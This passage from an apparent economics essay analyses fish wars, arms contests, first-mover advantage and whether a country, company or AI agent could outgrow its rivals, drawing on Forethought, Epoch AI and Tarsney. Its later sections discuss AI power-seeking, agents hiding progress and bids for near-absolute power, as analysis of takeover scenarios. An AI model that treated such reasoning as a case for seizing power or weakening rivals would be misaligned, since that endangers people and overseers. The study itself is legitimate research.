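ln a + 0.923 ln(1 − a − b).

It wants the share left to be 0.923 × a. Since the countries are identical, they catch equal shares, and the two catches and the remainder must add up to the whole stock:

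2a + 0.923a = 1.

Each country therefore catches 34.2% of the fish, and together they leave 31.6%. They leave less than a joint owner would because each country weighs the fish left in the sea against only its own catch, not the whole catch.

The stock is constant when it equals √(k × stock), that is, when it equals k. Rivalry therefore lowers the long-run stock by about a third, from 0.48 to 0.316. The total yearly catch falls less, from 0.250 to 0.216.

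Greater patience would not fix this. Even without discounting, the rivals would leave only a third of the fish, while a joint owner would leave half. More rivals would leave even less, with ten countries leaving about 8%.

With a fixed last year, the shares quickly approach these long-run values as one works back from the end.

| Years remaining after this one | Share left by a joint owner | Share left by two rivals |
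|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 29.1% |
| 5 | 47.4% | 31.0% |
| Very many | 48.0% | 31.6% |

The fishery therefore has a turnpike with or without rivals. With rivals it simply runs at a lower stock.

### Moving common property somewhere safe

In Levhari and Mirman's model, countries consume what they catch. An agent that can store what it takes has another option. Tornell and Velasco (1992) use this option in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Economic Growth* to explain why capital leaves poor countries. In their model, several interest groups can draw on a common stock of capital, and each can also invest privately in something less productive that the others can't draw on, such as a bank account in a rich country. The paper shows that adding this inferior investment may reduce the damage from common ownership.

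Suppose two groups share a fund that grows by 10% a year. Each values every doubling of its spending equally and discounts the future at 5% a year, so it spends 5% of the fund each year. Together they spend all the growth, and the fund stays the same size. Now suppose each group can open a private account that pays 9%. Money left in the fund earns a group only 5%, because the other group spends the rest of the growth, so both rush to withdraw. If each gets half, it spends 5% of its account each year, and the account grows by 4%.

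Each group's spending starts at half its old level but exceeds that level after about 17 years. At their discount rate, both groups are better off. They would be worse off at a private return of 7%, and would break even at about 8.5%. Either way, they have abandoned the most productive asset available because they could not rely on keeping what it produced.

Competition can make final-state planners drain a shared stock immediately, even though they have no wish to spend early. Suppose two such planners share 100 units that grow by 20% per period, while private stocks grow by only 10%. The first to act can take everything, and if they act together they get half each. If both waited ten periods, each would finish with about 310 units. But either could take the whole stock one period before the end and finish with about 568. Knowing this, the other would act a period earlier still, and so on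 back to the start. In equilibrium, both take their halves immediately and finish with about 130.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the planners want to do with their stocks on the last day. Planners with opposed goals would all take from the shared stock early and then hold the slower-growing private asset. But Radner's theorem would rule out this path for a single owner over a long enough horizon.

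### Arms and the price of holding on

In these examples of shared stocks, taking uses no resources and the victim cannot resist. Economists who study conflict add a choice between arms and productive goods, often called guns and butter.

In the simplest contest, two agents compete for a prize of 100 units, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on arms. An agent that spends x against a rival's y expects

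100 × x ÷ (x + y) − x.

If both choose x to maximize this, each spends 25. Together they spend half the prize on arms, and since the spending is equal, neither has a better chance than if both had spent a single unit. With arms in the model, keeping a stock secure takes resources that cannot also be used to make it grow.

The agents can use their armed strength to bargain over a division of the prize instead of fighting for it. Fighting usually destroys part of the prize, so in a single encounter both can do better by settling. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) show in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that over a longer horizon war can be the best choice, even if neither side misjudges the other's strength. If doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow too, the rewards of war can compound. A settlement divides what is available now but gives up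 the chance of a permanent advantage.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014) worked out and tested a simple version in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. Two agents compete for a prize of 100 units in every period, and each must spend 30 on arms to keep its position. If they settle, they divide the prize equally, and each has 20 left after spending on arms. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight destroys 30 units of that period's prize. The loser is eliminated, so the winner receives all 100 units in every later period and no longer needs arms.

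In the first period, fighting leaves each agent with 5 units on average, or 15 fewer than settling. In every later period it gives them an average of 50, or 30 more than settling, because nobody has to buy arms. If p is the probability that the game continues for another period, fighting is better when

30 × p ÷ (1 − p) > 15,

which holds whenever p is above 1/3. In the general formula, the critical value is the amount that fighting destroys, divided by that amount plus both sides' spending on arms. So expensive arms make war more attractive, and destructive wars make it less so.

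In the experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this choice repeatedly with changing partners. The instructions used the neutral words "split" for settlement and "flip" for conflict. Conflict occurred if either partner chose it.

| Probability of continuing | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
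|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The jump from the first row to the second supports the theory, but choices in the last two rows differ little even though the advantage of fighting grows from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that risk aversion and the order of the rounds may have affected some choices. The experimenters set the payoffs, including the most important feature, that the loser never returns. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to such payoffs, but not how often real conflicts have them.

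Both agents would do better under a promise to disarm than under war or armed peace, since each would receive 50 units in every period. But if one agent secretly buys 30 units of arms and attacks its unarmed neighbour, it keeps 40 units in the first period and 100 in each later one, so it gains whenever p is above 1/6. The victim can no longer punish the attack.

The prospect of war can also discourage trade. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) find that a country with much greater resources than its neighbour may choose not to trade with it at all, because the neighbour's gains would help pay for its arms. This choice becomes more likely as the chance of future conflict rises. The earlier argument that an agent would cooperate as long as trade brought in more than force therefore leaves out the disadvantage of strengthening a possible enemy.

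### When repeated dealings sustain restraint

In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, concern for the future can support cooperation. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can make its cooperation depend on how the others behaved, so players who care more about the future have more to lose by cheating.

*Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) applies this idea to the fish war by letting countries respond to each other's past catches, and gives conditions under which the outcome is efficient. For example, the countries could agree to catch 26% of the stock each and leave 48%, as a joint owner would. If either ever catches more, both go back to catching 34.2% forever.

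A country that cheats does best by catching about 38% of the stock. After allowing for the smaller stock it leaves behind, it gains as much as it would from a 12% larger catch in one year. But the return to rivalry hurts it as much as losing about 11% of its catch in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.96, the loss is more than twenty times the gain. The agreement would hold at any discount factor above about 0.55.

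Jess Benhabib and Roy Radner (of the 1961 turnpike theorem) study the same problem in *Joint Exploitation of a Productive Asset*. They start from the common belief that players who cannot make binding commitments will overuse a shared asset, and note that earlier examples, including the fish war, had confirmed it. They also analyze efficient equilibria that rest on trigger strategies, in which cheating causes a lasting change in how the others behave.

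The fishery has at least two possible long-run stocks, 0.48 and 0.316, depending on what the countries expect of each other. But they can sustain the higher stock only if the future is open-ended. If both countries knew which year was the last, the agreement would break down from that year backward, as the first two rules did in the 120-unit example. Final-state planners with a fixed last day would therefore have difficulty cooperating this way.

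Restraint may also be incomplete. *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium* (Garfinkel, 1990) finds that threats and punishments between nations that meet repeatedly will generally not support full disarmament. But *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019) finds that peace without arms can arise even in a single-period model, depending on how destructive war would be, how much of their output the agents can keep secure and how evenly they share resources at the start.

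In the fishery, patience helps countries keep to their agreement, but in McBride and Skaperdas's contest it leads to war. The outcomes differ because winning the contest leaves the winner with no rival, while a country that overfishes today still faces a rival with the same boats next year.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how long an advantage lasts. For example, the loser of the contest might later return at full strength.

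| Periods before the loser returns | Probability of continuing above which fighting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| Forever | 0.33 |

If the loser can rearm by the next period, fighting destroys 30 units and saves nothing, so settlement is better however much the agents care about the future. But if victory brings even one period of safety, war becomes attractive to sufficiently patient agents. Repeated dealings can sustain restraint if players can detect cheating, expect to meet again and remain able to retaliate. A longer horizon favours conflict if one victory could remove a rival for good, and more so if staying armed in peacetime uses many resources.

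### Insecure ownership and accumulation

The turnpike planner accumulates patiently because whatever she leaves in production today will still be hers tomorrow. Without that security, claim (b), that agents accumulate, can reverse for a shared stock. The fishing countries let their shared stock shrink, and the final-state planners divide theirs on the first day and put it to worse use. An agent may still build up private holdings, but it will prefer those that are hard to take and may use much of their growth to guard them.

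Claim (c), that accumulation sets agents against others, now has support that it lacked in von Neumann's economy. An agent can have a reason to weaken others even if they own nothing it wants, because eliminating them would end its spending on defence. This reason applies whether the agent wants ships or grain, and it can grow stronger the further ahead the agent plans. It disappears if others can recover quickly or if the agents have a reliable way to enforce a promise to disarm. An AI agent that moved its resources into safe but unproductive forms would therefore reveal little about its final goal, but it might reveal how secure it expected its property to be.

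## Can one agent outgrow its rivals?

An agent might overcome a rival without war by growing so much faster that the rival no longer matters. Whether it can do so depends on how growth changes with size.

### How a lead evolves

Take two agents that start with 1 and 2 units of capital. Under constant returns and equal growth rates, the second always has twice as much as the first. But with increasing returns or research that feeds on itself, the larger agent may grow at a faster rate. If each agent adds capital at a rate equal to the square of its stock, an agent that starts with Y₀ units has

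Y₀ ÷ (1 − Y₀t)

units at time t.

| Time | Smaller agent | Larger agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.49 | 1.96 | 100 | 51 |

This is hyperbolic growth again, and the larger agent's stock would become infinite at time 0.5.

The lead can also be measured in time. The smaller agent reaches the larger one's starting capital of 2 units at time 0.5, and from then on it follows the same path with a constant delay of 0.5. The faster the agents grow, the larger the gap in capital this delay produces. A six-month lead gives an agent 41% more capital than its rival if capital doubles every year, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month.

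Copying can keep a follower close. Suppose the leader's technology doubles every year, while the follower's own research adds half a doubling a year. Without copying, the follower falls another half-doubling behind each year. If copying also closes half the gap by the end of each year, the gap settles at half a doubling, or six months of the leader's progress. If copying closes only a fifth of the gap, it settles at two doublings, or two years. If the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's, any amount of steady copying eventually closes the gap.

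### Building first

A leader can also use its head start to discourage rivals from growing. Michael Spence modeled this in 1979 for a new market where firms can invest only at a limited rate. The leader keeps investing, and the follower stops early because the leader's capital has made further investment unprofitable. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed the model with feedback strategies in 1983. They showed that capital works as a commitment if its owner cannot get rid of it. They also found equilibria in which both firms stop investing early, because each expects that if it resumed investing, the other would too.

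A variant of the earlier duopoly shows the effect. Each unit of capital still earns 12 minus the two firms' total stock each year, but capital in this version never wears out, has no resale value and costs 3 a year in interest. If the two firms build at the same time, each holds 3 units and earns 9 a year after interest. If one firm can finish building before its rival starts, it earns more by building 4.5 units, because the rival's most profitable response is then to build only 2.25. The leader earns about 10.1 a year and the follower about 5.1.

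This would not work if the leader could sell its capital at cost. Once the rival had settled at 2.25 units, the leader would earn more by cutting back to about 3.4 units, and a rival that expected this would build more than 2.25 units from the start.

The advantage is larger under increasing returns. Suppose each firm must also pay a fixed cost every year it operates, whatever its size.

| Fixed cost per year | Leader's capital | Follower's capital |
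|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0 |

At a fixed cost of 4, the leader builds slightly more than it would without a rival, just enough to make entry unprofitable. At a fixed cost of 6, it builds 4.5 units, the same amount a monopolist would choose, and the rival still stays out, even though two firms that started together could both have made a profit at that cost.

Even a small lead can have this effect. In 1983, Fudenberg, Tirole, Richard Gilbert and Joseph Stiglitz studied patent races, in which only the first firm to finish wins anything. For example, a race might have a prize of 100, a cost of 2 per step, and a limit of one step per firm in each period. If one firm is eight steps from the end and the other is nine, the leader will certainly continue, because it has only 16 left to pay. The follower would spend money only to finish second, so it quits immediately.

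The four economists found that competition survives if the follower can leapfrog the leader, or move ahead without first drawing level. For example, if each payment of 2 also bought a 5% chance of a breakthrough that won the race at once, the follower would gain 3 per period on average by staying in. Leapfrogging can also happen if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower might then get ahead before the leader reacts.

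### When a lead provokes rivals

In these models, a follower that gives up loses only the prize or some profit. If a follower instead expects to lose everything, it has less reason to give up and may have a reason to attack.

If the smaller agent does plan to attack, accelerating growth gives it a reason to do so early. Suppose each agent's chance of winning a war is its share of their combined capital. In the first table, the smaller agent has a 33% chance at the start, 14% at time 0.4 and 2% at time 0.49. An agent that expects to catch up by copying can instead wait, because its chances improve with time.

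A lead is therefore more likely to deter rivals if they can see it, cannot overtake the leader and can accept being second. It is more likely to provoke them if it is growing but not yet decisive and threatens their survival. A leader that understood this might hide its progress or try to make a credible promise to leave others alone.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the argument about accelerating growth to economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work. Countries could then spend their output on more machine labour, which would produce more output. If every country's growth accelerated in the same way, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of world output, without having to break any international norms. The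 article is explicitly speculative and deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

It considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, so the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. The United States and its allies already have that much. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is impossible, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73%.)

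The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs, and semiconductors are the clearest example. Forethought considers a case where a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves their shares unchanged. The leader could accept that as a short setback, or use the threat of it to negotiate better terms. But this assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output and the others lost nothing, its share would fall to 33%. The setback might also not be short, because in the equation above an economy cut to a third takes three times as long to explode.

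Forethought finds the third objection, the spread of technology, the most convincing. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. They can train models on the outputs of the leader's AI systems, take its chips and robots apart, and spy on it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping factories abroad build robots, for example in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. It thinks a group of allies is most likely to attempt this, by extending today's controls on chip exports, though a small group that had seized power might also try.

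A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying once AI systems do the research, because no humans would know the secrets and there would be no human spies. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. These conditions are demanding, since other nations would have an obvious reason to attack and embargo a small nation that was about to overtake them.

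The last objection is that forming a bloc would set a precedent for splitting it. If 51 of 100 equal people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by an ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

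The article also considers unclaimed resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If every country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, shares would not change. But a country that was temporarily far ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming these resources. Without them, it would eventually run out of technologies to discover, and the others would catch up.

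### Could one company do it?

Forethought thinks it plausible but unlikely that a single AI company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before losing that monopoly. In Forethought's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion.

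Binder estimates far slower growth for an automated economy. At the top of his central range, a growth rate of 2 a year, $1 trillion would become about $4.5 trillion in nine months. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. According to a later note in the article, the company might first have a burst of software progress, which could make much faster growth possible.

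Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that could start such a burst: AI improving its own software, AI designing better chips, and AI building more chips. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, the paper gives very rough odds that progress would speed up once AI had automated each set of tasks.

| What AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Longest delay in the loop | Who would probably gain most |
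|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | About 50% | Months, to train a new model | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, mainly in the US |
| Software research and chip design | About 75% | Many months, to produce new chips | The above, plus the semiconductor supply chain in countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |
| Software research, chip design and chip production | About 90% | Years, to build factories | A broad industrial base, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

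Training a leading model takes about three months, so a developer with a seven-month lead could train two new generations before a rival reached its starting point, but nobody could build a chip factory in that time. A short lead is therefore most valuable in the software loop, which Forethought considers least certain to accelerate. The full loop is more likely to accelerate, but it is slower and involves more owners, so it would be harder for one owner to outgrow the others.

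### How long do AI leads last?

The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language-model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, no later model had led for even 100 days. Seventeen models took the top place in that period and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

These figures make the competition between companies look closer than it was, because they include lead changes between models from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini lost the lead after 96 days to o1, another OpenAI model. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a lead change, even if the increase is within the margin of error.

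How far followers lag is more useful for judging whether anyone is pulling away. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The lag was six months under a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

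The gap between countries is similar. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that China was closing the gap quickly, citing Kimi K3, a Chinese model that nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced one at a fraction of the cost. But in November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of limits on chip exports and on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

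Copying seems to be a large part of why Chinese AI developers are so close behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones closely. Following includes distillation, reusing proven methods, reading published research and spying. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the American lead might survive the delay.

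So far, the record looks more like the example in which copying keeps the gap steady than the one in which the leader pulls ahead. But it comes from a period when people did most of the research and companies sold their best models soon after finishing them. It also measures capability, whereas the turnpike models concern stocks, and a sixteenfold lead in computing power is much larger than a seven-month lag in capability suggests. Even a constant lag could become decisive if growth sped up. If capital doubled every month, an agent seven months ahead would have 128 times as much as its rival.

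### The appeal of near-absolute power

The size of an agent's lead also affects how much instrumental convergence can predict about its behaviour. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected utility maximizer wants, it can do no better than to have absolute power, because it can then choose its favourite outcome. No agent will ever have absolute power, but he shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

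Most choices are harder to predict because agents with different goals want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes good mainly wants to prevent the few bad ones, while one that finds most outcomes bad mainly wants to make the few good ones more likely. Near-absolute power would let either agent get what it wants.

The chance of success matters too. Suppose three agents rate outcomes from 0 to 1. Each can keep what it has or bid for near-absolute power. All three rate a successful bid 0.95 and a failed one 0.

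| Value of settling | Chance of success above which the agent makes a bid |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 95% |

If the chance of success is 97%, all three agents make a bid, and an observer can predict this without knowing which agent is which. If the chance is 20%, only the agent with little to lose makes one. An agent among equals usually faces low odds, as in the second case. Tarsney writes that in a world with many powerful parties, seeking power carries great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. We might then be able to predict fairly little about what the agent will do from instrumental convergence.

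He leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, several friends order a pizza, and each is so deferential that the others would accept any topping he suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes at least partly a contest once agents want different things and will not defer to each other. An agent close to dominance would then have to weaken the others to achieve it, unless its growth alone had made them unimportant.

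### When rivals stop mattering

The single-optimizer model becomes useful again once a rival is too weak to block the leader's best path, even if the rival survives. In the example of Radner's proof, the planner could spend at most 21 periods off the von Neumann ray. If a rival could destroy up to a tenth of what the comparison path would have delivered, c would fall from 0.10 to 0.09, and the bound would rise only to 22 periods. The rival would matter much more if the damage it could do grew with the horizon.

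Accelerating growth may let a leader pull away from its rivals, but it also removes the fixed ceiling in Radner's proof. The classical theorem could therefore apply only after growth had levelled off, and by then the leader might own almost everything. During the race, agents with different goals might still want the same chips and power stations, but they would want them to win it. The mix of resources that wins a race could differ from the mix that grows fastest in balance. For example, the leader in the duopoly with a fixed cost of 4 built more than a single owner would have wanted, purely to keep its rival out.

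A dominant bloc would also need to act as one agent. Fifty-one people who had outgrown the other 49 might start to compete among themselves, and a country whose companies sell to foreigners might never take the lead its size allows. If rivals copy every leader quickly enough to stay within a few months of it, and growth is too slow for a lead of a few months to be decisive, no agent will be able to ignore the others. Models of competition, including those in which war can benefit an agent, would then describe agents' choices better than a model with one planner.
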